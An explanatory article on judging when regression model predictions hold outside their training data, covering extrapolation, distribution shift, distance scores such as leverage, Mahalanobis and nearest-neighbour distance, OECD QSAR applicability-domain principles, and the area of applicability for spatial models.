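# Deciding when a regression model's predictions can be relied on outside its training data

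## Regression models and predictions outside their training data

A regression model is a formula or computer program that predicts a number from other numbers. People build it from past cases where they know the right answer, then use it on cases where they don't. At the drug company GSK, for example, sensors inside the fermenters that make vaccine record dissolved oxygen, pressure and temperature, and a model uses the readings to forecast the batch's yield. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) takes that plant as its starting point. The model is built from historical batches, but raw materials, equipment and surroundings keep varying. Because it returns a yield for any set of readings, even one unlike those in the historical batches, somebody has to decide whether to believe the forecast.

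The readings are *features*, the input numbers that describe a case. The *label* is the true value of the quantity being predicted, obtained by experiment, simulation or observation. The labelled cases used to build the model are its training data. Morgan and Jacobs (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science*, write the relation as Y = F(X) + ε, where X is the features, Y is the labels, F is the true relation and ε is random noise that averages to zero. Training approximates F, which nobody observes directly. The modeller picks a type of formula, such as a straight line or a neural network, and a fitting procedure adjusts its parameters until the predictions are close to the training labels.

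### A straight line fitted to a sine curve

Suppose F is known to be y = sin x, without noise, and we have labels at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model is a straight line. Least squares, the standard way to fit one, finds the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of the squared *residuals*, where a residual is the true value minus the predicted value. The five points are symmetric about the origin, so the intercept is 0, and the slope is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x², which is 2.162 / 2.5, or about 0.865.

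| x | True value, sin x | Prediction, 0.865x | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (training) | −0.84 | −0.86 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 (training) | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.05 |
| 0 (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 1 (training) | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| 2 (new) | 0.91 | 1.73 | −0.82 |
| 3 (new) | 0.14 | 2.59 | −2.45 |

The line fits the sine curve very well between −1 and 1. At x = 3 it misses by 2.45, which is more than the distance between the curve's lowest and highest points. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2007) calls a prediction within the range of the training features interpolation and one beyond that range extrapolation. Its guidance says extrapolation gets less reliable with distance because nobody can be certain that the model continues to hold. In this example the model stops holding because the sine curve bends away from the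 straight line.

Modellers condense many residuals into one figure. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the residuals with their signs dropped. With ŷ for the prediction and n for the number of cases,

MAE = Σ|y − ŷ| / n.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the residuals, averages them and takes the square root:

RMSE = √(Σ(y − ŷ)² / n).

Both come in the units of the label. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and it climbs well above it when a few errors are much larger than the rest. R² compares the model with the laziest alternative, which is to predict the average label ȳ every time:

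R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A model that predicts every outcome exactly has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean of the outcomes has an R² of 0. A least-squares line with an intercept can't have a negative R² on its training data, but it can on other data.

On the five training cases, the line has an MAE of 0.028, an RMSE of 0.033 and an R² of 0.997. At x = 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the same line has an MAE of 1.28, an RMSE of 1.52 and an R² of about −19.6. The training figures are correct, but they measure the line's fit over a different range of x.

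### What a random split measures

Errors on the training cases make a model look more accurate than it is, since a flexible enough formula can reproduce its training labels and still predict badly elsewhere. The usual check is a random split, which means shuffling the labelled cases, training on most of them, and computing the error on the rest. This detects memorising but not failures of extrapolation, because the training and test cases come from the same pool. On a thousand test cases drawn at random between −1 and 1, the line's MAE is about 0.03. A million such cases would give a more precise estimate of that error but no information about the error at x = 3.

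The same holds for real data. OECD uses a series of alcohols, each one carbon atom longer than the last. A chemist who has measured the narcotic effect of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol can predict that of pentanol from a straight line against molecular weight, because pentanol sits between its neighbours. Methanol is lighter and octanol heavier than anything in the training data, so OECD places both outside the range the model covers. If the chemist had measured all eight alcohols and held one out at random, there would have been a 75% chance that it had a neighbour on each side.

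Conformal intervals, whose width comes from the errors on held-out cases, have a mathematical guarantee about how often they contain the true value, but it depends on the same condition. *Beyond Heuristics* (Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues, 2026) states that the guarantee assumes the held-out compounds and the new ones come from the same input space.

*Control data* are labelled cases that a modeller keeps out of training and uses only to measure errors or to set thresholds. The choice of cases determines what the measurement covers. Control data from between x = 2 and x = 3 would have revealed the line's errors at once. Control data also have to be kept out of every earlier step. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns that a developer who uses test chemicals to calibrate or select a model will very likely overestimate how well it predicts new ones. Some of the experts who worked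 on the framework wanted it to explain how to measure performance on new chemicals, but the group left the topic out because there was no scientific consensus.

### Shifted inputs and changed relations

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when the line is used at x = 3, where y is still sin x. In other cases the inputs look the same but the relation between input and output has changed. Suppose the instrument that measures y starts adding 0.5 to every reading. At x = 0 the line still predicts 0, but the label is now 0.5, even though x = 0 is typical of the training inputs.

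A shift in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and labels call for different checks. A distance score, which rates how unlike the training data an input is without using its label, can detect a shift in the inputs. Detecting a changed relation takes new labels, because nothing computed from the features alone can reveal it. In a vaccine plant, a batch hotter than any on record would be a shift in the inputs, while a new supplier's raw material that alters the yield without affecting the sensor readings would be a changed relation.

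Which of the two a modeller faces can depend on the choice of features. OECD reproduces a model of acute toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small freshwater fish, that has a single feature:

log(LC50) = −0.723 log Kow − 2.159.

LC50 is the concentration that kills half the fish, and log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. The predicted LC50 falls to about a fifth with each extra unit of log Kow. The 86 training chemicals all poison fish by one broad mechanism, polar narcosis. An ester with a halogen atom right beside its carbonyl group may have a log Kow within the training range, yet OECD reports that such esters react with large biological molecules and are far more toxic than plain esters. If the model receives only log Kow, the relation between its input and toxicity has changed for this ester. If the model also receives a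 feature that records the halogen, the change appears as a shift in the inputs, which a check without labels can flag.

The toxicity of some aldehydes follows log Kow until the molecules have more than ten carbon atoms, when the mechanism changes and the relation no longer holds. The OECD judges that the hardest cases to identify in advance are chemicals that the organism converts into other substances. For example, certain dihydroxybenzenes turn into reactive quinones, so the model uses the features of the original chemical rather than those of the substance that does the damage.

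### Noise and ignorance

Predictions can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to any shift. One is noise, the scatter in the labels that makes a repeated measurement give a somewhat different number. Another is ignorance, which is what the model lacks because it has too few training data, data in the wrong place, or a formula of the wrong shape. The *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* separates the variability of the data, which it links to validation, from the fact that a model only partly represents reality, which it links to the limits of where the model applies.

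The sine example shows the size of both errors. If each of the five labels has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted line has a standard deviation of only 0.045 at x = 0, because it combines five measurements. At x = 3, the same noise gives the prediction a standard deviation of about 0.2. Repeating every measurement a hundred times would reduce this to 0.02, but the error of 2.45 would remain because it comes from the shape of the formula.

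Standard statistics gives little warning of this, because the textbook formula for a prediction interval assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. For the original noiseless fit, the 95 per cent prediction interval at x = 3 runs from about 2.3 to 2.9, only twice as wide as at x = 0, but the true value is 0.14. *Limits of Prediction for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery* incorrectly states that confidence intervals become infinite outside the range of calibration.

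Sources disagree about how accurate a model can be even within the range of its training data. *Assessment of Prediction Confidence and Domain Extrapolation of Two Structure–Activity Relationship Models* states that predictions are intrinsically no better than the experimental data behind them. The *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* states that a model that is reliable within its limits will be more accurate than an individual measurement. They seem to be referring to different kinds of error. Random scatter averages out over a training set, as it did at x = 0, but a fault built into the test remains. OECD notes that oral tests on mammals may register only a tenth of some chemicals' true lethal potency, and a model trained on such results will reproduce the fault however many there are.

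New labels reduce the uncertainty caused by missing data if they come from the region where the model lacks labels. In *active learning*, a rule selects which cases to label next. Morgan and Jacobs describe rules that balance choosing cases with the best predicted outcomes against choosing cases from thinly sampled regions where the model is uncertain. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on new labelled cases. *Transfer learning* uses a model trained in one setting as the starting point for learning another with fewer labels, and fine-tuning is a common way to do this.

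### The applicability domain

The practice of stating where a model works developed with quantitative structure–activity relationships, or QSARs. These models, which include the minnow equation, predict a chemical's effects, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure or physical properties. The first QSARs covered single families of chemicals, such as the alcohols, whose limits were obvious, but regulators had to assess whole inventories of industrial chemicals with no such clear limits.

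In March 2002, two chemical industry associations held a workshop in Setubal, Portugal, that proposed six principles for judging quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs). One called for a definition of the model's domain of applicability. *The Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (OECD, 2004) describes how an OECD expert group tested the principles in eleven case studies and reworded them. OECD member countries agreed on the resulting five principles in November 2004. The third is that any QSAR proposed for regulatory use should come with "a defined domain of applicability" (OECD, 2004).

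This is guidance, and it is less strict than it sounds. Some coordinators of the work had worried that mandatory principles, if too strict, would leave few acceptable models, and the OECD experts settled on a list of information that regulators would find useful. The experts left it to others to decide how to tell whether a given chemical falls inside a domain, or whether predictions inside it are good enough. The principles still matter in law. Since 2007, the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, has allowed companies to use QSAR predictions where experimental data are lacking, provided they justify the model's validity. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* treats the OECD principles as the requirements for doing so.

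The 2007 guidance defines the *applicability domain* as the space of chemical structures and responses in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability". Generalized to any regression model, the domain is the region of inputs in which predictions meet a stated standard, so it changes with the standard. In the sine example, the line's domain runs from about −1.07 to 1.07 if an error of 0.05 is tolerable, and from about −1.72 to 1.72 if an error of 0.5 is tolerable.

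By 2023, OECD had learned that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions, and it added principles for judging each prediction. One is that the substance should lie within the model's domain. If it clearly doesn't, the assessor should discard the prediction unless there is a valid reason to keep it, such as when a value is needed and no experiment is technically possible. However, developers don't always state what a model's domain is. In *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, Evangelista and Papa (2025) reviewed 86 models, published between 2010 and 2024, that predict whether a chemical interferes with thyroid hormones, and found that the developers often did not explicitly define the domain.

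When developers do define an applicability domain, they seldom measure reliability itself. Jeliazkova and colleagues point out that the tools in use mostly score similarity to the training compounds and assume that predictions for similar compounds are reliable. The assumption is reasonable, but a compound similar to the training compounds can still be predicted badly, and a novel one accurately. Khurshid and colleagues likewise stress that such scores track accuracy only on average. The scores are appealing because a new input's distance from the training data is quick to compute, whereas the prediction error is unknown until somebody obtains the label.

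## Measuring distance from the training data

General-purpose distance scores use nothing but the features of the training cases, and they differ in what counts as far. The simplest is a check on feature ranges, also known as the bounding box. A query, meaning a new input that needs a prediction, passes if for every feature j

minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in training case i. The check treats the training data as if they filled a rectangular box evenly, which they seldom do. In a training set of adults' heights and weights, a man 195 cm tall who weighs 45 kg could pass, because each number occurs somewhere in the data even if the combination doesn't. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* notes that principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them, solves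 this problem. It doesn't help with empty regions inside the box.

The *convex hull* fits more tightly. It is the smallest convex shape that contains every training point, so with two features it looks like a rubber band stretched around them. A query x lies inside if some weighted average of the training points reproduces it:

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) credits Courrieu with first using the convex hull of the training data, in 1994, to mark where a neural network's output is valid. Constructing the hull becomes impractical with many features, as *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns, but a query point can be tested without constructing it. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) used linear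 programming to check whether each query point is a weighted average of training points. The hull test assumes that the space between training points is as well covered as the points themselves.

Ranges and hulls give a yes or a no. The other scores give a number, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

*Leverage* comes from linear regression. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per case and a column of ones for the intercept. The leverage of a query x is

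h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

which for a single feature reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

For the straight line fitted to five points of a sine curve, leverage is 0.2 + x²/2.5, which gives 0.6 at x = 1, 1.8 at x = 2 and 3.8 at x = 3. The average leverage of the training cases is p/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of cases, and the usual warning value is three times that average. For the line, which has two parameters, this is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. The query at x = 1 is below the warning value, and those at x = 2 and x = 3 are above it. Leverage reaches 1.2 at about x = 1.58, where the line is already off by 0.37.

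Leverage also determines the variance that noise in the labels gives a prediction. This is exactly hσ² if the true relation is linear and the noise has variance σ². Chemists still use leverage. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a paper on a family of fluorinated chemicals, combines it with the bounding box and gives the warning value as 3(p + 1)/n. This is the same rule, because the paper's p leaves out the intercept.

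*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a query is from the mean μ of the training data, taking their covariance matrix S into account:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)).

With one feature, the Mahalanobis distance D is the number of standard deviations between the query and the mean. With several, moving a given distance from the mean increases D less in directions where the data are more spread out. D suits data that form a single elliptical cloud. For a linear model with an intercept, the leverage is h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where n is the number of training points, so it ranks queries in the same order as D.

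The distance to the *k nearest neighbours* ignores the mean and averages the distances to the k closest training points:

dₖ = (1/k) Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖, summed over the k closest.

It assumes no overall shape, but it does assume that the features are on comparable scales. *Kernel density* places a small bell curve of width s on each training point and averages them. With p now the number of features,

f(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2s²) / (n(s√2π)ᵖ).

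A low density means that few training cases are nearby. The result depends heavily on the width s. A narrow width gives high density only close to individual training points, while a broad one smooths over the gaps between them.

| Score in the sine example | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range and the hull | yes | no | no |
| Leverage (warning value 1.2) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
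| Mahalanobis distance | 1.26 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Kernel density, s = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.023 | 0.00005 |
| Size of the line's error | 0.02 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

### Four hard cases

All the scores get the sine example right. Other shapes of data separate them.

Suppose twenty training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the label is the squared distance from the centre. Every training label is then 1, so a model that predicts 1 everywhere fits the training data perfectly, but it is wrong at the centre, where the true value is 0. The centre lies within the range of both features and inside the hull. It is also the mean of the data, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and its leverage is the lowest possible. By those two measures, the centre is the safest place to predict. Nearest-neighbour distance does better, because the centre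 is 1 away from the closest training point, while neighbours on the ring are only 0.31 apart. With s = 0.3, the kernel density at the centre is about a thirtieth of its value on the ring.

Suppose the training data are a hundred points evenly spaced between −1 and 1, plus a stray one at x = 5 that might be a typing error. The gap between 1 and 5 is now inside both the range and the hull. A query at 4.9 is only 0.1 from its nearest training point, but the only evidence nearby is that point's label, which may be wrong. The query's average distance to its five nearest training points is 3.2, against about 0.04 for a typical training point. Leverage, which was useless on the ring, also works well here, giving 0.41 against a warning value of 0.06. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) instead gives each training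 compound its own threshold, depending on how the data are distributed around it.

Irrelevant features make all the scores less reliable. Suppose there are a hundred independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only one affects the label. A query that is four standard deviations from the mean in that feature but ordinary in the other 99 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 16 + 99 = 115. The average training case has 100, and about one in seven has more than 115, so the query looks unremarkable. Conversely, a query that is unusual only in irrelevant features will look far from the training data. The hull test is affected even more. When there are more features than training cases, the training points all lie in a flat slice of the feature space, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that a new point will almost never belong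 to the hull.

Suppose the true relation is the line y = 0.865x instead of sin x. At x = 3 the leverage is still 3.8 and the nearest training point is still 2 away, but the prediction is exactly right. None of the distance formulas contains y, so the scores are the same for the line and the sine curve. This example shows that a model can make correct predictions outside its training set, although *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial on neural networks, states that it cannot. *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding* reports a few compounds that lay far from the others but close to the fitted line, which it calls good leverage points.

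Distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, but it doesn't measure the prediction's error. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should detect the inputs on which a particular model errs, and that these inputs change with the model. For example, a multiple of sin x fitted to the same five labels would have predicted the value at x = 3 perfectly, even though x = 3 would have been just as far from the training data.

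### How closely distance follows error in practice

Measuring an input's distance from the training data can help identify unreliable predictions when the model's own prediction intervals do not. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* describes a linear model, trained on data from 2001 to August 2016, that forecasts how many people enter a Chicago train station each day. Its RMSE was 865 riders over the next two weeks, but 17,200 in June 2020, during the pandemic. For 1 June, the model predicted about 20,100 riders, and the actual number was two. Its 95 per cent prediction interval ran from 15,900 to 24,300, no wider than in 2016. But a distance from the centre of the training data, computed from earlier ridership at twenty stations, put the June 2020 inputs at or above the 99.7th percentile of the training cases.

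The *Comparison* tested the scores on models of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how strongly a chemical builds up in living things. One model had 378 training compounds and five features. The table gives the number of compounds each score flagged and the accuracy on the rest, measured by Q². Q² is an R² for test compounds that uses the training mean as its baseline.

| Score | Random test set of 95: flagged | Q² of the rest | 108 compounds from another source: flagged | Q² of the rest |
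|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.797 | 0 | 0.616 |
| Feature ranges | 0 | 0.797 | 2 | 0.678 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 0.789 | 31 | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 0.791 | 5 | 0.624 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 8 | 0.797 | 13 | 0.745 |
| Kernel density | 29 | 0.831 | 46 | 0.766 |

On the random test set, only kernel density improved accuracy, while the hull and Mahalanobis distance made it slightly worse than using no filter. This is expected, since a random split produces no shift for a distance score to detect. On the compounds from elsewhere, every score helped. Kernel density gave the best Q² but rejected 43% of the compounds, while the five-neighbour distance gave most of the improvement and rejected 12%. The density score is probably strict partly because its cut-off was based on training compounds, which add to the density at their own positions, while new compounds do not.

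The sets are small, so a few compounds can change the ranking. With a second model, the compounds that Mahalanobis distance flagged had smaller errors than those it did not flag, on both test sets. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* finds no universally accepted method.

An earlier attempt at a general-purpose score for regression added the neighbours' labels. de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, designed the RETRO-score with a large retailer's sales forecasts in mind. The method drops the tenth of the training cases that the model fits worst, compresses the features if there are more than 15, and finds the query's K nearest neighbours among the remaining cases. Then

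R = −(βd₁ + (1 − β)d₂),

where d₁ is the average distance to the neighbours, d₂ is the gap between the prediction and the neighbours' average label, and β is normally 0.5. A score near zero means that the query has close neighbours and that the prediction agrees with their labels.

They tested the score in 117 settings, using 13 datasets and nine combinations of a model with a cause of error. The correlation between the score and the absolute error averaged −0.561, where −1 would be perfect, but it ranged from −0.02 to −1.00. The average may overstate how well the score works, because for ten of the datasets they created the distribution shift by pushing important features far beyond their usual values. Using the neighbours' labels also doesn't resolve the linear case. With two neighbours and no filtering, the score at x = 3 is almost the same whether the truth is a sine curve (−2.09) or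 a straight line (−2.10).

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) tested a distance score on a *surrogate*, a fast model that stands in for a slow simulation. They trained it to imitate MAAP, a program that simulates severe reactor accidents. The surrogate forecasts ten quantities, such as pressures and temperatures, over 72 hours, using each prediction as input for the next step. The score is the average Mahalanobis distance between the predicted states and the training states, so it can be computed without running MAAP to the end.

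Forecasts failed for 35 of 1,100 held-out accident scenarios, meaning they were less accurate than always predicting each quantity's average. A randomly chosen failed forecast has a larger distance than a randomly chosen successful one 89.5% of the time. Jeong and colleagues set a distance threshold that 40% of the scenarios in one half would pass, then applied it to the other 550. There, 202 forecasts passed, and the other 348 (63%), including all 18 failures, had to be replaced by runs of MAAP, the slow program. Jeong and colleagues chose the 40% level after comparing several options on the same scenarios, so the finding that no failures passed still needs to be confirmed on new ones.

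They warn that "a small self-distance cannot rule out a large error". A wrong forecast can stay close to states that occur in the training data, and averaging over three days can hide a brief excursion. This happened with the temperature at the core exit. Across four training runs, an average of 8.8% of the accepted forecasts failed at least one temperature check, for example by missing the peak by more than 100 K. The distance score ranked these failures only slightly better than chance (0.579, where 0.5 is chance). The Mahalanobis formula's assumption of an elliptical cloud may also weaken the score. For an earlier version of the surrogate, with distances computed from the true trajectories, the rank correlation with error was 0.70 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.79 for a nearest-neighbour distance.

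### The objection that distance tests are too strict

If distance from the training data isn't the same as error, a distance test will reject some predictions that a good model would get right. With many features, it might reject nearly all of them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points goes to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100, that threshold is about eleven trillion points.

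Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked 10 of the internal features that a trained network computes for images. On each of three datasets, at least 90% of the test images fell inside the training hull. With 30 features, only 0 to 14% did. They conclude that all models in use today are extrapolating, and that being outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model performs.

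Their experiments concern images, but Zeni and colleagues found the same in regression models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. When the data were reduced to two dimensions, every test case lay inside the training hull. With the 10 to 20 dimensions the models needed to reach their best accuracy, almost none did, even for a small gold cluster whose structure never rearranged during the simulation. A hull test would therefore have rejected almost every accurate prediction.

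In one set of tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) removed from the training data every material containing a given chemical element, then predicted the formation energies of those materials. The better of two models had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. A rule against using a model on elements absent from its training data would have blocked all of these predictions.

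Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* states the objection most bluntly. The company, which promotes its own drug-design algorithm, points out that image classifiers do equally well whether or not a similar image was in the training set, and expects better algorithms to let chemistry models predict well outside their narrow domains too. But it measures similarity pixel by pixel, so irrelevant features are again a problem, and the closest match to a Persian cat may be an electric fan with the same pattern of light and dark. In the company's drug data, error rises with distance for every algorithm it tried, including its own.

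Research shows that lying outside the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to reliability in high dimensions, but this does not rule out distance scores in general. A test case can be outside the hull and still have many training cases around it. Zeni and colleagues estimated the density of training points around each test case as (k − 1)/(MV), where M is the number of training points and V is the volume that holds the k nearest. Average force errors rose as this density fell, although the exact relation varied with the system and the model.

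Li and colleagues similarly found that an element's absence from the training data was a poor guide to error, but that distance in the right features was a fairly good one. The models that did well describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a missing element can still resemble familiar ones. When they mapped the materials by their features, the test cases in the successful tasks lay mostly in regions that the training data covered well. In the tasks that went badly, such as those for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the test cases lay mostly outside those regions, and adding training data helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse.

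The hull is still somewhat useful when there are few features. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) built hulls from five features and found low errors inside them for four datasets of oxides and perovskites. Most errors outside the hulls were also low, but some were large. Rejecting every prediction outside such a hull therefore discards many good predictions to avoid a few bad ones. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* describes a less strict version that enlarges the hull by a margin.

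Some designers openly accept that their filter will reject some correct predictions. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, built a filter for reactor instruments whose reliability score decays exponentially with distance from the training points. It rejects any prediction without enough training data nearby. They tested it on a deliberately poor model of fuel temperature, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C. For a type of accident absent from the training data, about 27% of the model's predictions were wrong. Among the predictions the filter accepted, only 5.5% were wrong, but it also rejected 35.5% of the correct predictions. For types of accident that were in the training data, it rejected only 6.3% of the correct predictions. Allowing a greater distance would keep more correct predictions but also let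 more errors through, so the right setting depends on how harmful a wrong temperature is compared with a needless rejection.

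## Distance measures that use knowledge of the field or the task

A distance score depends on which features it includes and how they are weighted. In the earlier example with a hundred features, a query was four standard deviations from the mean in the only relevant feature, but the other 99 made its overall distance look ordinary. Suppose a chemist who knows which feature is relevant multiplies the other 99 by 0.1 before computing distances. The query's squared distance from the mean is then about 17, against an average of about 2 for the training cases. If the chemist mistakenly keeps an irrelevant feature at full scale and multiplies the relevant one by 0.1 along with the rest, the query's squared distance is about 2.1, close to the training average.

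Knowledge of the field can also guide the choice of features. Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues (2020), in *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials*, suggest using this knowledge to decide, for example, whether the features should describe a material atom by atom or as a whole.

### Similarity between molecules

Chemists often describe a molecule by a *fingerprint*, a row of ones and zeros that records which structural features it has. *Advancing the activity cliff concept* describes two common designs. MACCS checks for 166 predefined fragments, while ECFP4 records the surroundings of each atom. *Tanimoto similarity* is the number of features two molecules share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If the molecules have a and b features and share c of them,

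T = c / (a + b − c).

If two molecules have 10 and 12 features and share 8, T = 8/14, or 0.57. The formula leaves out features that both molecules lack. With MACCS, the two would agree on 160 of the 166 entries, but 152 of those agreements are shared absences, which are weak evidence that the molecules are alike.

A modeller can turn this into a distance score by taking 1 − T for the most similar training molecule, as *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification* does. If that molecule has a similarity of 0.57, the score is 0.43.

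Chemists don't agree on how similar two molecules must be to count as similar. *Exploring the Chemical Space of Urease Inhibitors* gives 0.5 to 0.55 as the common cut-off when searching for pairs of similar molecules, but uses a stricter 0.6, which the pair above would miss despite meeting the common one. The description of the molecules matters too. When *MSI* ranked molecules by their similarity to aniline, toluene came ninth with ECFP4 and Tanimoto similarity but first with a Mahalanobis distance on a different numerical description. Both molecules are a benzene ring with one small group attached, but aniline is a base and toluene isn't, so the better ranking depends on the property being predicted.

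The hard case for any such measure is an *activity cliff*, which Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath (2020), in *Advances in exploring activity cliffs*, define as a pair of structurally similar compounds with a large difference in potency against a given target. Changing a single atom can alter how strongly a molecule binds by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* A thousandfold change is 3 units on the logarithmic scale that chemists generally use for potency. In such a case, a model that gives the new molecule roughly the same potency as the similar one in its training data will be off by about 3 units, even though the Tanimoto distance between them is close to zero. More elaborate models have this problem too. In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*,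 van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) tested 24 machine-learning methods on data for 30 biological targets, and all of them performed poorly on these compounds.

Tanimoto similarity makes this mistake because it counts every feature equally. It also doesn't depend on the label, which *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) notes is a drawback of any fixed structural distance. In the fathead minnow example, the halogen that makes some esters far more toxic changes only a small part of the fingerprint, so they still look similar to plain esters. A chemist who knows the mechanism can add a rule that flags this fragment, but nobody can write such a rule for an undiscovered mechanism.

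### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they train a model on field samples and then predict a quantity such as soil life or tree cover for every cell of a map, including places nobody has sampled. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, cite a global map of soil nematodes that covers central Africa and north-east Asia without any training data from either. They propose marking the *area of applicability*, where the model's error is on average the same as in cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others.

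The method weights each feature by its importance to the model:

1. Subtract each feature's training mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, this is how much the squared error rises when the modeller shuffles that feature's values.
3. Find the distance from the query to the nearest training point.
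4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
5. Compute the same index for every training point, using the nearest training point in a different fold. The 95th percentile of these values is the threshold, and queries above it are outside the area.

If the nearest training point is 2.46 away and training points are on average 2.29 apart, the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. The fifth step uses other folds because the cross-validation error comes from predictions made at those distances. That error therefore gives no information about queries much farther away.

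Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile by experiment. They invented 81 quantities that depended on the climate across Europe, so that they knew the true values everywhere, and trained random forests on 25 to 100 randomly placed samples. Over 972 such trials, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by an average of only 0.002. In the example they describe in detail, the quantity ran from 0 to 1 and the model was trained on 50 samples. Its cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, while its true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

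When Meyer and Pebesma weighted the features, the index's correlation with the absolute error rose modestly, from 0.62 to 0.71. The standard deviation of the predictions from the forest's trees, a common uncertainty estimate, did not follow the pattern of the errors.

The area also depends on how the modeller sets up the cross-validation. In a second example, the 500 samples lay in 50 tight clusters. Random cross-validation put near-identical neighbours in different folds, which gave an RMSE of 0.021 and a small area around the clusters. Holding out whole clusters gave an RMSE of 0.039 and a considerably larger area. Each RMSE was close to the true error within its own area (0.024 and 0.043 respectively), but quoting the first RMSE for the larger area would understate the error there.

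These are favourable tests because the invented quantities were clear functions of the climate, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation when the features explain the label poorly. They also acknowledge that no formal statistical argument supports the weighting. Taking the logarithm of a feature would leave a random forest's predictions essentially unchanged but could greatly alter the area.

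The method requires less expert input than a fingerprint does, since the importances come from the model. But someone still has to supply the right features and design the folds, and the importances can be wrong for the new places. If nearly all the training sites are free of frost, shuffling the number of frost days will hardly change the error, so the feature gets almost no weight. A mountain site can then look similar to the training sites even if frost determines what grows there. Meyer and Pebesma suggest that experts could set the weights before modelling, which would help if the experts know about the frost.

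### Counting the training points nearby

The dissimilarity index uses only the nearest training point, so one isolated sample can make all predictions near it look reliable. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) adds the *local point density*, the number of training points whose distance from the query is within the threshold for the area of applicability. This count is 0 for a query outside the area and 1 for a query that is inside only because of a single sample.

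They use a newer default threshold, the largest cross-validated index after removing outliers (values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile).

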